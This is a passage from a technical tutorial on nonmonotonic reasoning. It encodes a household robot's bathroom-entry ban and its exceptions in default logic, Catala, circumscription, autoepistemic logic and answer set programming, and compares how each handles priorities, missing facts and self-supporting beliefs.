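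Seminormal defaults can fail in the same way if they form a circle. In TU Dresden's example, p holds by default unless q does, q unless r does, and r unless p does. Any attempt to apply these defaults fails, so there is no extension. The original bathroom pair contains no circle. Whether the ban applies depends on `exception`, which depends on the facts about falls and carers, not on `forbidden`. Any consistent facts about `occupied`, `fallen` and `carer` therefore give exactly one extension.

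Łukaszewicz restored both guarantees for all defaults by changing the definition of an extension. If every further step would make an attempt fail, his version stops and accepts the beliefs reached so far. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses these modified extensions for obligations and permissions. They don't suit the bathroom pair, because the exception no longer reliably overrides the ban. If the robot applies the ban first in case 2, applying the fall default would make the attempt fail, so the procedure stops and accepts a modified extension that contains `forbidden`. A second modified extension doesn't contain the ban.

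*Another perspective on Default Reasoning* raises a more basic objection: defaults that are not normal conflict with rational monotonicity, the principle that a new fact should overturn a conclusion only if the reasoner had expected the fact to be false. In case 1 the robot concludes `forbidden` without concluding `¬fallen`. Learning that the occupant has fallen should therefore leave the ban in place, but in case 2 the ban lapses. The robot could satisfy the principle by presuming `¬fallen` from the start, but it would then hold a belief about the occupant's condition without evidence, and other rules might rely on that belief. For this rule, giving up the principle seems the smaller drawback.

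### Assumptions that cannot all be true

Default logic requires each justification to be consistent with the robot's beliefs, but does not require the justifications to be consistent with one another. Antoniou gives an example, due to Poole, of a robot that knows one of its two arms is broken, but not which. By default, an arm is usable unless it is broken. The justification for the first default is that arm a is intact, and for the second that arm b is intact. Each is consistent with what the robot knows, so both defaults apply, and both arms are usable in the only extension. A household robot might then use its broken arm to try to lift someone.

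Constrained default logic, a variant by Schaub, requires all assumptions to be consistent together. In the arms example, it produces two extensions, each with one usable arm. Antoniou also describes a traveller who packs a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good. Packing both is sensible even though the two assumptions contradict each other. Reiter's version therefore suits precautions of this kind, but the arms example requires Schaub's stricter version.

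A program can also go wrong by saving its conclusions as facts. In an example from Makinson, one default yields a, and another yields ¬a if "a or b" is known and a can consistently be false. With no facts, the only extension contains a, and therefore "a or b". Storing "a or b" as a fact creates a second extension, which contains ¬a. Schaub's remedy is to store the conclusion as a new default, with the assumptions used to derive it as its justifications.

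### Catala, default logic for statutes

Like the bathroom rule, statutes give a general case first and exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present Catala, a programming language for such texts. They built it on prioritised default logic, in which whoever writes the rules ranks the defaults that might clash. The law professor Sarah Lawsky had already argued that this logic suits statutes best. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each paragraph directly below it.

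At the core of the language is the default term:

```
⟨ e1, ..., en | condition :- value ⟩
```

The terms e1 to en are exceptions, and each may be a default term with its own exceptions. To evaluate a default term, Catala evaluates its exceptions first.

- If two or more exceptions are valid, it raises a conflict error and the program stops.
- If exactly one is valid, its value is the result.
- If none is valid, Catala falls back on the base case. The result is `value` if `condition` is true, and otherwise the term is empty.

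An empty term differs from one with the value `false`, which counts as a valid answer. The value of `forbidden` in the bathroom can be written as three nested terms:

```
⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | occupied ∧ fallen ∧ carer :- true ⟩
    | occupied ∧ fallen :- false ⟩
  | occupied :- true ⟩
```

In case 1 both inner terms are empty, so the base case gives `true`. In case 2 the middle term gives `false`, which overrides the base case. In case 3 the innermost term gives `true` and overrides both. If nobody is in the bathroom, the whole term is empty, but Catala's `rule` syntax for yes-or-no conditions supplies `false` as a starting value.

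Each layer repeats the conditions of the layer outside it, because a Catala exception does not inherit them. The Catala manual warns about this with a fictional tax code. One article sets a rate of 30% for incomes above $100,000, and a later one lowers it to 25% in overseas territories. If the programmer writes only "overseas" as the condition of the later article, the 25% rate also applies to people there who earn $100,000 or less.

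Catala's conflict rule is stricter than anything in Reiter's logic. Suppose the family adds a burst pipe as a second exception to the ban, alongside the fall. If the pipe bursts while an unattended occupant is on the floor, both exceptions are valid and would let the robot in. Catala still stops with an error, because it treats two valid exceptions as a conflict even if they give the same result (*CUTECat*, Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024). In Reiter's version, both defaults would conclude `exception` without a conflict. The Catala author has to rank the two, for instance by nesting the burst pipe inside the carer's term, where it overrides everything else. Stopping makes sense for a tax office, where an official can look at the file. A robot outside the door would need another rule for what to do if its program stops.

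Catala also leaves out default logic's treatment of missing facts. A program aborts if it reads a variable that nobody has supplied, so in case 1 the record would have to include `fallen = false`, as it did for the classical formula. Catala therefore helps an author add and rank exceptions, but not reason from an incomplete record. Its manual urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends the default terms to express what the law obliges or permits.

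#### Section 121 of the US tax code

Merigoux and colleagues tested the design on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which a lawyer working with them considered one of the hardest in the code. Paragraph (a) exempts profit from selling a home from income tax if the taxpayer owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) replaces that cap with $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years.

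In Catala the cap has two definitions, shown here without the code that works out whether paragraph A applies:

```
definition gain_cap equals person1.gain_cap

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

If a single owner who qualifies makes a profit of $400,000, the first definition applies, so $250,000 is exempt and $150,000 counts as income. For a couple with the same profit who satisfy paragraph A, both definitions apply, but the exception overrides the first, so the whole profit is exempt. Without the word `exception`, Catala would still accept the program, but the program would stop with a conflict error on that couple's tax return.

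Other paragraphs are harder. If a couple does not meet the conditions of paragraph A, their cap is the sum of the caps each spouse would have if unmarried. A surviving spouse can keep the $500,000 cap for two years after the death if the couple met the conditions immediately before it. Programmers and tax lawyers working together covered about 15% of the section, including its most used exceptions, in four two-hour sessions.

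#### The compiler proof

Catala translates default terms into ordinary programming languages. The most delicate step is translating them into a small functional language with error handling, and Merigoux and colleagues proved this step correct using F\*, a proof assistant. They showed that if a default term evaluates to some value, the translated program evaluates to the translation of that value. They also showed that the translation preserves types, so an expression for a yes-or-no answer still gives one.

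Merigoux and colleagues report that the proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines. While writing it, they found that the theorem they had first intended to prove was false, so they proved a variant. The proof does not cover every language feature, and the working compiler does not run the proved code. The proved code and the compiler each contain about 100 lines for the translation, which the team compared by eye. Such a proof also cannot show that a programmer has understood the statute.

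Lawyers have to check that the code matches the law by reading it. Merigoux and colleagues gave part of the section 121 program to 18 law students with no programming experience, after replacing a "less than or equal" sign with "greater than or equal". After ten minutes of reading and fifteen of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and two of those seven spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but the other five had missed a reversed comparison. The students were French and the statute was American, which probably made the task harder.

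#### The missing exception in French family benefits

The team also translated the rules for French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The translation was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. It computed a household's monthly benefit in about 150 milliseconds, or in half a millisecond once compiled.

The program agreed with the French government's online simulator on the team's test cases. The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so the team read its source code, which belongs to a project called OpenFisca. They found that the code was missing an exception in article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from the income cap on the benefit. OpenFisca corrected the mistake after the team reported it.

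The team found the error by reading two programs and the law side by side, after their tests had shown no difference. Writing in Catala made them go through the law article by article, which probably helped more than the formal meaning of default terms did.

Goutagny and colleagues later automated part of the search. Their tool, CUTECat, runs a Catala program on one input, records which conditions were true, and uses a solver to find an input that would make the program take a different path. On the French housing benefits, with 19,655 lines of law and code, it generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. It reports inputs for which two exceptions conflict or no definition applies. If an exception is omitted, like the one for overseas families, the program applies the base case and returns an amount without either error, so a lawyer has to compare that amount with the law.

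## Writing the rule in circumscription and autoepistemic logic

Circumscription keeps the conditionals of classical logic and changes only which models count. The author gives each rule an abnormality predicate, written `ab`, that marks the cases in which the rule does not apply. A conclusion then has to hold only in the models with as few abnormal cases as possible. The bathroom rule needs two of these markers:

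```
occupied ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden
fallen ∧ ¬ab2 → ab1
carer → ab2
```

The first line forbids entry to an occupied bathroom unless `ab1` is true. The second makes `ab1` true after a fall unless `ab2` is true, and the third makes `ab2` true when a carer is present.

Read as classical premises, these lines cannot prove the ban from `occupied` alone, because no premise supplies `¬ab1`. Mott notes in *Default non-monotonic logic* that the proof that Tweety flies fails for the same reason. Circumscription makes both conclusions follow by discarding models.

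### Minimal models

Circumscription compares models by the set of abnormality atoms that are true in each. A model is minimal if its set does not properly contain the set of any other model of the same rules and facts. The number of atoms does not matter, so a model with the set {`ab1`} is not preferred to one with the set {`ab2`, `ab3`}.

In case 1, where the only fact is `occupied`, both markers can be false. Models in which both are false are preferred to all others, and the ban applies in each of these models, so `forbidden` follows.

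McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, expressed the idea as a formula. In a slightly simplified form, let A(ab, Z) stand for all the rules and facts, where Z contains the other predicates that may change during the comparison:

```
A(ab, Z) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀Z′ [ A(ab′, Z′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x))
                       → ∀x (ab(x) ↔ ab′(x)) ]
```

The first part asserts the rules and facts. The rest applies to every alternative ab′ and Z′. If the alternative also satisfies A, and everything abnormal under ab′ is already abnormal under ab, then ab and ab′ must be identical, so no such alternative can have fewer abnormal cases. The formula is second-order because ∀ab′ ranges over predicates, whereas first-order quantifiers range only over individual things.

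To use the formula, one substitutes a well-chosen alternative into it. If the ban is the only rule and `occupied` the only fact, one can set `ab1′` to false and `forbidden′` to true. This alternative satisfies the ban, and it has no abnormalities, so none can fall outside the original ones. The formula then yields `ab1 ↔ false`, which means `¬ab1`, and from this the ban gives `forbidden`.

McCarthy calls the choice of substitution "wishful thinking". In his example, birds normally fly and ostriches normally do not, so he substitutes "birds that are not ostriches" for the things that fly. An interactive proof checker accepted the 27-step proof that exactly those birds fly. He concluded that circumscription would not be practical until the reasoning became much more automatic.

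The circumscribed formula does not always have a first-order equivalent. McCarthy reports Lifschitz's result that it has one if the axioms are all "for all" statements and contain no functions. The bathroom rule meets that condition, even when written for every room in a house.

### Minimised, fixed and varying predicates

Whoever writes the rule must also classify each predicate that is not minimised as varying or fixed. A varying predicate can change if that helps to reduce the abnormalities, but a fixed predicate cannot, because circumscription compares two models only if they agree on it.

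Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter (2009), in *The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic*, show how much the conclusions depend on which predicates are fixed and which vary. In their example, mammals normally live on land, whales are mammals that do not, and Flipper is a mammal but not a whale. If habitats are fixed, nothing follows about where Flipper lives, because a model with Flipper at sea is compared only with other models that have Flipper at sea. If habitats vary, it follows that Flipper lives on land. If `whale` varies too, it also follows that there are no whales unless one is recorded, such as Moby Dick.

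In the bathroom, `fallen` and `carer` must vary. If they were fixed, a model of case 1 with an unattended fall would be compared only with other models that contain an unattended fall. All of these have some abnormality, so one of them would be minimal and `forbidden` would not follow. Bonatti and colleagues state the general principle that a sentence containing only fixed predicates follows from the circumscribed rules exactly when it follows classically.

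### Two minimal models after a fall

Suppose the facts are `occupied`, `fallen` and `¬carer`, so that the robot should be free to enter. If the author minimises both markers together, there are four combinations to check:

| `ab1` | `ab2` | Status | `forbidden` |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | violates the fall rule | |
| true | false | minimal | open |
| false | true | minimal | true |
| true | true | allowed, but not minimal | open |

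Two minimal combinations remain. With `ab1`, the fall suspends the ban, as intended. With `ab2`, an unexplained exception suspends the fall rule, so the ban stays in force. Neither the ban nor permission follows, because neither holds in every minimal model.

In classical logic the fall rule is equivalent to `fallen → ab1 ∨ ab2`. The rule's author meant `¬ab2` as an assumption and `ab1` as a conclusion, but the formula loses this distinction. Adding the rule `carer → ab2` does not restore it, because that rule makes a carer sufficient for `ab2` but not necessary.

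Prioritised circumscription repairs this by minimising the markers in an order the author chooses, here with `ab2` first. With no carer present, `ab2` can be false, so every model in which it is true is eliminated. The fall rule then forces `ab1` to be true in the remaining models.

Access control has the same problem. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, users normally have no access to a confidential file, but staff, who are also users, normally do. If the two rules' abnormality markers have equal priority, an ordinary member of staff may or may not have access, because either rule can override the other. Bonatti and colleagues give the staff rule priority because it is more specific. Their definition allows a partial order, so the rule author can leave unrelated rules unranked. A model with extra abnormalities under one marker can be preferred to another model only if it has fewer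 under a marker of higher priority. Bonatti and colleagues add that neither default logic nor autoepistemic logic can encode inheritance with such priorities rule by rule.

### Getting from "no ban" to permission

Even if the author minimises `ab2` first, `¬forbidden` does not yet follow in case 2. When `ab1` is true, the ban no longer applies, but `forbidden` can still be either true or false. The author also has to minimise `forbidden`, and do it last.

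Other priority orders fail on case 1. If `forbidden` were minimized before `ab1`, the minimal models would avoid the ban by making `ab1` true without any fall, and the robot could enter every occupied bathroom. If the two had equal priority, one minimal model would contain the ban and another would contain the unexplained abnormality, so no verdict would follow.

Minimising `forbidden` also makes it dangerous to let `occupied` vary. When the occupancy sensor gives no reading, the model with the fewest bans has nobody in the bathroom, so the robot would conclude that the room is empty. McCarthy warns of a similar result when `penguin`, `ostrich` and `canary` may all vary along with `bird`, because minimisation then removes every abnormality by leaving no birds. He keeps `bird` fixed because people decide what is a bird before they decide what flies. The rule's author should likewise keep `occupied`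 fixed.

With the order `ab2`, `ab1`, `forbidden`, the three cases come out as intended:

| Case | Known facts | True markers | Verdict | Also concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `occupied` | none | `forbidden` | `¬fallen`, `¬carer` |
| 2 | `occupied`, `fallen` | `ab1` | `¬forbidden` | `¬carer` |
| 3 | `occupied`, `fallen`, `carer` | `ab2` | `forbidden` | |

If the author instead fixed `fallen` and `carer`, the same order would produce the equivalences `ab2 ↔ carer`, `ab1 ↔ fallen ∧ ¬ab2` and `forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬ab1`. Together they give the classical formula `forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer)`. McCarthy describes circumscription as a way of compiling a slightly higher-level language into mathematical logic, and here the result is the formula an author would otherwise have written by hand. Letting the two atoms vary adds the facts that the classical formula needed, `¬fallen`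 in case 1 and `¬carer` in case 2.

Those additions are also a weakness. In case 1 the robot concludes that the occupant has not fallen, although nobody has checked. The default logic version reached the same verdict without any belief about her condition. Circumscription cannot do so with these rules. An unattended fall lifts the ban in any model where it occurs, so the ban follows only if minimisation removes all such models. The author can reduce this problem by writing `fall_reported` instead of `fallen`. The robot then concludes only that nobody has reported a fall, which is true.

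### Cancelling a rule instead of ranking it

McCarthy's own bird rules avoid priorities. In his scheme, each exception cancels the rule above it outright, and a separate default states what normally happens instead. He calls the first kind of line a cancellation of inheritance axiom. The bathroom rule in this style takes five lines:

```
occupied ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden
fallen → ab1
fallen ∧ ¬ab2 → ¬forbidden
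fallen ∧ carer → ab2
occupied ∧ fallen ∧ carer ∧ ¬ab3 → forbidden
```

A fall now implies `ab1` whether or not `ab2` holds, so minimising all three markers together gives the right verdict in each case. The third line also proves `¬forbidden` directly, so the author no longer has to minimise `forbidden`. McCarthy notes that without a cancellation axiom only a disjunction would follow, as happened with the three-line version.

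His scheme needs two lines for each exception. The three-line version with priorities needs only one more line, `burst → ab1`, to let the robot in after a burst pipe. In both versions, the rule's author also has to add `burst` to the list of varying predicates. If she forgets, `burst` stays fixed, so some minimal models of case 1 include an unreported burst pipe, and the ban no longer follows in an ordinary occupied bathroom. McCarthy kept this list in a separate "policy" database and admitted that having to extend it for each new kind of thing was awkward.

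The markers also determine which rules an exception suspends. McCarthy observes that everything is abnormal in some way, so he attaches each abnormality to one aspect of a thing. If the ban on entering and a ban on filming shared one marker, a fall would suspend both, and the robot would be allowed to film the person on the floor.

Sharing a marker is sometimes reasonable. In an example McCarthy takes from Reiter, people normally live in the same city as their wife and in the same city as their employer, but one man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. With separate markers, circumscription implies that he lives in one of those two cities, but with a shared marker it implies nothing about where he lives. McCarthy thought drawing no conclusion might be preferable, because someone who breaks one of the two patterns is more likely to break both.

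### Autoepistemic logic and the operator L

Autoepistemic logic has a general way to distinguish a fall from a known fall. For any sentence p, `L p` means "it is believed that p", and `¬L p` means that p is not among the beliefs. The bathroom rule becomes:

```
L occupied ∧ ¬L exception → forbidden
L fallen ∧ ¬L carer → exception
```

The robot must not enter if it believes that the bathroom is occupied and does not believe that an exception applies. If it believes that someone has fallen, an exception applies unless it also believes that a carer is there.

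Moore defined the acceptable sets of beliefs by a fixed-point equation, as Reiter did for default logic. Write A for the facts and rules and Cn for "all classical consequences of". A set T is a stable expansion of A if

```
T = Cn( A ∪ {L p : p is in T} ∪ {¬L p : p is not in T} )
```

To find an expansion, one guesses a complete set of beliefs T, then adds `L p` to the premises for every sentence p in T and `¬L p` for every sentence p not in T. One then draws all classical conclusions, treating each `L p` as an atom. If the result is exactly T, then T is an expansion.

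In case 1, `fallen` can't be derived from the premises, so `¬L fallen` holds and the second rule yields nothing. Then `¬L exception` holds as well, and the first rule yields `forbidden`. In case 2, `L fallen` and `¬L carer` hold, so `exception` follows. `L exception` is then true, so the first rule no longer yields `forbidden`. In case 3, `L carer` blocks the second rule, so the first rule yields `forbidden` again. Each case has exactly one expansion. As in default logic, the expansion in case 2 contains neither `forbidden` nor `¬forbidden`.

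An author who wants a provable permission can drop the atom `exception`:

```
L occupied ∧ ¬L ¬forbidden → forbidden
L fallen ∧ ¬L carer → ¬forbidden
```

This version resembles the short default logic version that made the robot believe in a carer who was not there. It avoids that error because `¬L carer` is a condition on the robot's beliefs, so the robot cannot reason backward to a conclusion about the carer herself. In case 2, the only expansion contains `¬forbidden` and no claim about a carer. The short autoepistemic version still fails if the house also has the strict ban `wet → forbidden`, because an unattended fall on a wet floor then leaves the rules with no expansion.

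### Permission that supports itself

Suppose the robot may enter with approval, and somebody writes a rule that whatever it believes to be approved counts as approved:

```
L approved → approved
```

When nobody has approved anything, one expansion leaves out `approved`, so `¬L approved` holds and the rule does nothing. A second expansion contains `approved`, supported only by the belief in it. If we guess that T contains `approved`, Moore's equation adds `L approved`, the rule yields `approved`, and the result matches the guess.

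Default logic does not have this problem. The corresponding default is `approved : / approved`, with nothing between the colon and the slash because it makes no assumption. It applies only if `approved` already follows from the facts and other defaults, so it never grants approval itself. Reiter's construction uses the guess only to block defaults, whereas Moore's equation also uses it to satisfy prerequisites.

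Few authors would write such a rule in one line, but two departments can produce it by each writing half. If the robot's scheduler treats an entry as approved whenever it believes the nurse has approved it, and the nurse's software treats the entry as approved whenever it believes the scheduler has, the two rules support each other just as the single rule supports itself.

It might seem enough to reason sceptically, accepting only what holds in every expansion. The robot would then never conclude `approved`. But suppose the ban depends on the absence of approval:

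```
L approved → approved
L occupied ∧ ¬L approved → forbidden
```

With `occupied` as the only fact, one expansion contains `forbidden` and the other contains `approved`. Sceptical reasoning does not yield `forbidden` either, because the second expansion does not contain it, so a robot that enters whenever it cannot prove a ban would go in.

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011), in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, describe a case where a self-supporting belief is useful. A patient who takes a placebo may believe that she is getting better, become optimistic as a result, and get better because of her optimism. A robot's belief that it has permission does not make a nurse give it permission, so safety rules need a stricter definition.

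### Removing the unsupported expansions

Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, required better grounds for an expansion. He called an expansion moderately grounded if no other stable set of beliefs containing the premises has fewer sentences without `L`. This condition is enough for the single approval rule, since leaving out `approved` gives a smaller set.

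Requiring expansions to be minimal is not enough once the ban depends on approval. One expansion then contains `forbidden` without `approved`, and the other contains `approved` without `forbidden`. Neither includes the other, so both are minimal and the unsupported approval remains. Konolige's strongly grounded expansions exclude it by also limiting which rules may support a belief, but the result depends on how the author wrote the rules.

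Denecker and colleagues keep the formulas but change how a guess is checked. They describe beliefs through possible situations. The robot believes p if p is true in every situation it considers possible. The check starts from complete ignorance, with all situations possible, and each rule may then eliminate some of them. Negative conditions such as `¬L carer` may rely on the guess, but positive conditions such as `L fallen` must hold in the situations that remain. If the process ends with exactly the situations in the guess, they call the guess a stable extension.

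The approval rule involves two situations, one with approval and one without. The suspect guess is that only the first is possible. The process starts with both possible, so `L approved` does not hold and the rule eliminates neither. Both are still possible at the end, which does not match the guess, and the only acceptable state is one in which the robot does not know whether it has approval.

This agrees with what Moore wrote about inference rules without negative conditions. He described applying them repeatedly to the premises and collecting the results. Applied this way, `L approved → approved` produces nothing, so Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter's logic captures Moore's intuitions better than Moore's own definition does.

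Denecker and colleagues also describe a well-founded construction, which never relies on a guess. It starts with every situation undecided and settles one only when the rules determine its status, or when treating it as possible is consistent and adds to the robot's ignorance. The result is always unique but may leave some situations undecided. If it decides every situation, it is also the only stable extension. They recommend writing rule sets for which this happens, and an author can ensure it by avoiding circular dependencies through negative conditions. The bathroom rule has no circular dependencies, so it gives the same beliefs under Moore's definition and both of theirs.

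### Translating defaults into L-formulas

The similarity between the bathroom rule in default logic and in autoepistemic logic suggests a general translation. Konolige proposed one:

```
α : β / γ      becomes      L α ∧ ¬L ¬β → γ
```

The rule applies when its prerequisite is believed and the negation of its justification is not. Konolige (1987), in *On the Relation Between Default Theories and Autoepistemic Logic*, claimed that every default theory has an equivalent in autoepistemic logic and, more surprisingly, that every autoepistemic theory has an equivalent in default logic.

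The translation fails for the approval default. `approved : / approved` has one extension, without approval, but its translation, `L approved → approved`, has two of Moore's expansions. Denecker and colleagues recount that Konolige's translation turned out to be only partly correct. Georg Gottlob found a correct one in 1995, but he also proved that no correct translation can be modular, that is, can translate the defaults independently of the facts. An engineer who translates a robot's defaults into Moore's logic may therefore have to translate them again whenever the robot's facts change.

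Konolige's simple translation works if both sides use matching definitions, as Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński proved in *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* (2003). Reiter's extensions correspond exactly to the stable extensions of the translated formulas. Moore's expansions correspond to weak extensions, a looser notion for default logic that lets a default use its own conclusion as its prerequisite. For someone choosing a language, the test for accepting belief sets therefore matters more than whether rules are written with a colon or an `L`. Before relying on software for either logic, she can run the approval rule and check whether any result contains `approved`.

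The translation also clarifies what a default asserts. Denecker and colleagues point out that "most birds fly" and "every bird flies unless it is known not to" are different claims. If 95% of birds fly and nobody has identified the others, only the first is true. Reiter's notation expresses the second, so it is a poor substitute for statistics. It suits policies and conventions, such as a rule that departmental meetings take place on Wednesday at noon unless another time is recorded. The bathroom ban is such a policy, so the objection to defaults about "most" cases does not apply to it.

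In *On the Relation Between Autoepistemic Logic and Circumscription*, Konolige extended Moore's autoepistemic logic so that L-formulas can refer to arbitrary individuals, and showed that a class of the extended theories yields all the first-order conclusions of circumscription without priorities.

### Ambiguous reports and stated ignorance

Because circumscription works with classical models, everything that follows classically from the rules and facts still follows after minimisation. It also accepts any formula as a fact, including a report that does not settle which of two things happened. Suppose both bathrooms in a house are occupied, and a sensor in the wall between them detects a fall without showing which side it came from:

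```
fallen(a) ∨ fallen(b)
```

In default logic, this report lifts neither ban, because the fall default for each room needs a proof of a fall in that room and we have neither proof. The robot therefore remains in the corridor. The L-formulas have the same effect, since the robot believes neither `fallen(a)` nor `fallen(b)`. Denecker and colleagues give a similar example with hair colour. Most Swedes are blond and most Japanese have black hair, but if we know only that Boris is one or the other, Reiter's defaults do not let us conclude that his hair is blond or black. Whoever writes the defaults would have to add a combined one to allow that conclusion.

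Under prioritised circumscription, each minimal model has a fall in one of the bathrooms, and the ban on entering that bathroom does not apply. The robot can conclude that it is allowed to enter one of the bathrooms, but not which one. It can no longer prove either ban, so it could reasonably knock on both doors.

Minimisation also rules out a fall in both rooms, because a model with two falls has more abnormalities than a model with one. This goes too far, since the report allowed for both falls, and a robot that has found one person on the floor should not take this as evidence that the other is safe. Minimisation can also select unintended models when the rules describe a sequence of events, as in the Yale shooting problem.

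Autoepistemic logic is more useful when the rule itself concerns what the system does not know. Moore's example is a man who believes that he has no elder brother. Nobody has told him so, but he reasons that he would know if he had one. The bathroom counterpart is:

```
fallen → L fallen
```

In autoepistemic logic, the rule's author can add a sentence saying that if the occupant had fallen, the robot would know. When `fallen` is not among the robot's beliefs, `¬L fallen` holds and the robot concludes `¬fallen`. The added sentence states the closed-world assumption for a single fact, as a claim that can be true or false. It is true only in a room whose detector never misses a fall, so the author can leave it out for other rooms. After an accident, an inspector can check the sentence against the detector's record.

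She can also require the robot to have an answer:

```
occupied → L fallen ∨ L ¬fallen
```

Suppose the bathroom is occupied and the record does not show whether the occupant has fallen. Then `¬L fallen` and `¬L ¬fallen` both hold, which contradicts the rule, so no expansion exists. The rule cannot determine whether the occupant has fallen, but it reveals that the record is incomplete before the robot acts on it. A program that runs such rules needs a separate instruction for when no expansion exists, such as calling the carer.

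## Writing the rule in answer set programming

Answer set programming has the plainest rules of the four exception languages. They are built from atoms and negated atoms rather than arbitrary formulas, and solvers can run them as written. The bathroom rule takes two lines:

```
forbidden :- occupied, not exception.
exception :- fallen, not carer.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a full stop ends each rule. The conclusion on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. A fact such as `occupied.` is a rule without a body.

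### The reduct

To find an answer set, one guesses a set of atoms M, supposes that all other atoms are false, and tests the guess. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, explain Gelfond and Lifschitz's test along these lines:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not a` where a is in M.
2. Strip the `not` conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Start from the facts and apply these rules until they add nothing new.
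4. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

The first two steps leave a program without default negation, known as the reduct.

In case 2, suppose we guess `occupied`, `fallen` and `exception`. The ban has the condition `not exception`, so step 1 deletes it. The fall rule survives because `carer` is not in the guess, and step 2 strips `not carer` from it. The reduct is:

```
occupied.
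fallen.
exception :- fallen.
```

These lines yield the three atoms in the guess and nothing else, so the guess is an answer set. It does not contain `forbidden`, and the ban is lifted. The other cases work the same way:

| Case | Facts | Guess, besides the facts | Rules left in the reduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `occupied` | `forbidden` | `forbidden :- occupied.` and `exception :- fallen.` | forbidden |
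| 2 | `occupied`, `fallen` | `exception` | `exception :- fallen.` | not forbidden |
| 3 | `occupied`, `fallen`, `carer` | `forbidden` | `forbidden :- occupied.` | forbidden |

Other guesses fail. If we guess in case 2 that the facts lead only to `forbidden`, step 1 deletes nothing, the fall rule yields `exception`, and the result is larger than the guess. Another guess adds both `carer` and `forbidden`. If we read the rules as classical conditionals, this guess satisfies both, and no smaller part of it does. But the reduct contains nothing that yields `carer`, so the guess fails the test. The short version in default logic produced an unsupported carer in the same way, and circumscription needed a priority to exclude the equivalent model.

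Each case has only one answer set because no atom depends on its own absence. One can determine whether `carer` holds first, then `exception`, then `forbidden`. Eiter and colleagues call programs with such an order stratified, and every stratified program has exactly one answer set.

The test also rejects permission that supports itself, as when the scheduler and the nurse each rely on the other's approval:

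```
nurse_ok :- scheduler_ok.
scheduler_ok :- nurse_ok.
forbidden :- occupied, not nurse_ok.
```

If the bathroom is occupied and we guess that both have approved, step 1 deletes the ban. The other two rules cannot apply, because each requires the other's conclusion. The result therefore contains neither approval, so the guess is not an answer set. The only answer set contains `forbidden`, whereas Moore's definition also accepts the guess that both have approved.

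### The same rules as defaults

The rule `c :- a, not b` corresponds to the default `a : ¬b / c`. Eiter and colleagues state the general result for rules with a single atom, or a strongly negated atom, as their head. A set of such literals is an answer set exactly when its classical consequences form a consistent extension of the translated defaults. The bathroom program becomes:

```
occupied : ¬exception / forbidden
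fallen : ¬carer / exception
```

The second default is the same as in the default logic version. The first differs slightly because the earlier ban's justification was `forbidden ∧ ¬exception`. If another rule establishes `-forbidden`, meaning that entry is known to be allowed, the earlier default does not apply, but the program still derives `forbidden`. This contradicts `-forbidden`, so the program has no answer set. Adding `not -forbidden` to the body of the ban restores the earlier behaviour.

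As in default logic, saving a conclusion as a fact can change which other conclusions follow. Eiter and colleagues give a four-rule program whose only answer set is {a, b}. Adding a as a fact creates a second answer set, {a, c}. Stratified programs don't have this problem, so a robot could store `forbidden` for the bathroom without changing any other conclusion, as long as it discards the stored conclusion when the facts change.

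### Adding the burst pipe

The family's new exception takes one line:

```
exception :- burst.
```

When a pipe bursts in an occupied bathroom, this rule yields `exception` and the reduct loses the ban. The author doesn't have to edit the two old rules, or extend a list of varying predicates as in circumscription. If someone has also fallen, both exception rules derive the same atom without conflict, whereas Catala would stop with an error. As in default logic, a carer's presence does not cancel the new exception. If a plumber's presence should cancel it, the author can write `exception :- burst, not plumber.` instead.

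Exceptions are easy to add, but this makes the program harder to inspect. Any line in the program with `exception` as its head lifts the ban, so an inspector has to find every such line. Each ban also needs its own atom, such as `exception(entry)` or `exception(filming)`, just as it needed its own marker in circumscription.

### Removing a plan or recording a violation

So far, `forbidden` is only a conclusion, and a planning program could still choose to enter. One way to give the ban force is a constraint, which is a rule without a head:

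```
:- do(enter), forbidden.
```

It removes every answer set that contains both atoms. Eiter and colleagues explain the mechanism by rewriting such a constraint as an ordinary rule with a new atom:

```
falsity :- not falsity, do(enter), forbidden.
```

Suppose the last two conditions hold. If a guess leaves out `falsity`, the reduct derives it. If the guess includes `falsity`, step 1 deletes the only rule that could derive it. Neither guess is an answer set, so the rule eliminates the plan.

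The alternative is a rule that derives a violation:

```
broken(privacy) :- do(enter), forbidden.
```

The solver no longer discards the plan, and the plan's answer set records which rule it breaks. The choice matters most when every plan breaks a rule. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at night in an occupied bathroom, with no report of a fall. The robot can enter, phone the carer or wait. House rules forbid entry while the ban holds, phone calls at night, and waiting while an alarm sounds.

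```
occupied.  alarm.  night.

1 { do(enter); do(phone); do(wait) } 1.

forbidden :- occupied, not exception.
exception :- fallen, not carer.

broken(privacy) :- do(enter), forbidden.
broken(quiet)   :- do(phone), night.
broken(alarm)   :- do(wait), alarm.
```

The line with braces requires exactly one of the three actions. The program has three answer sets, one for each action, and each contains one violation.

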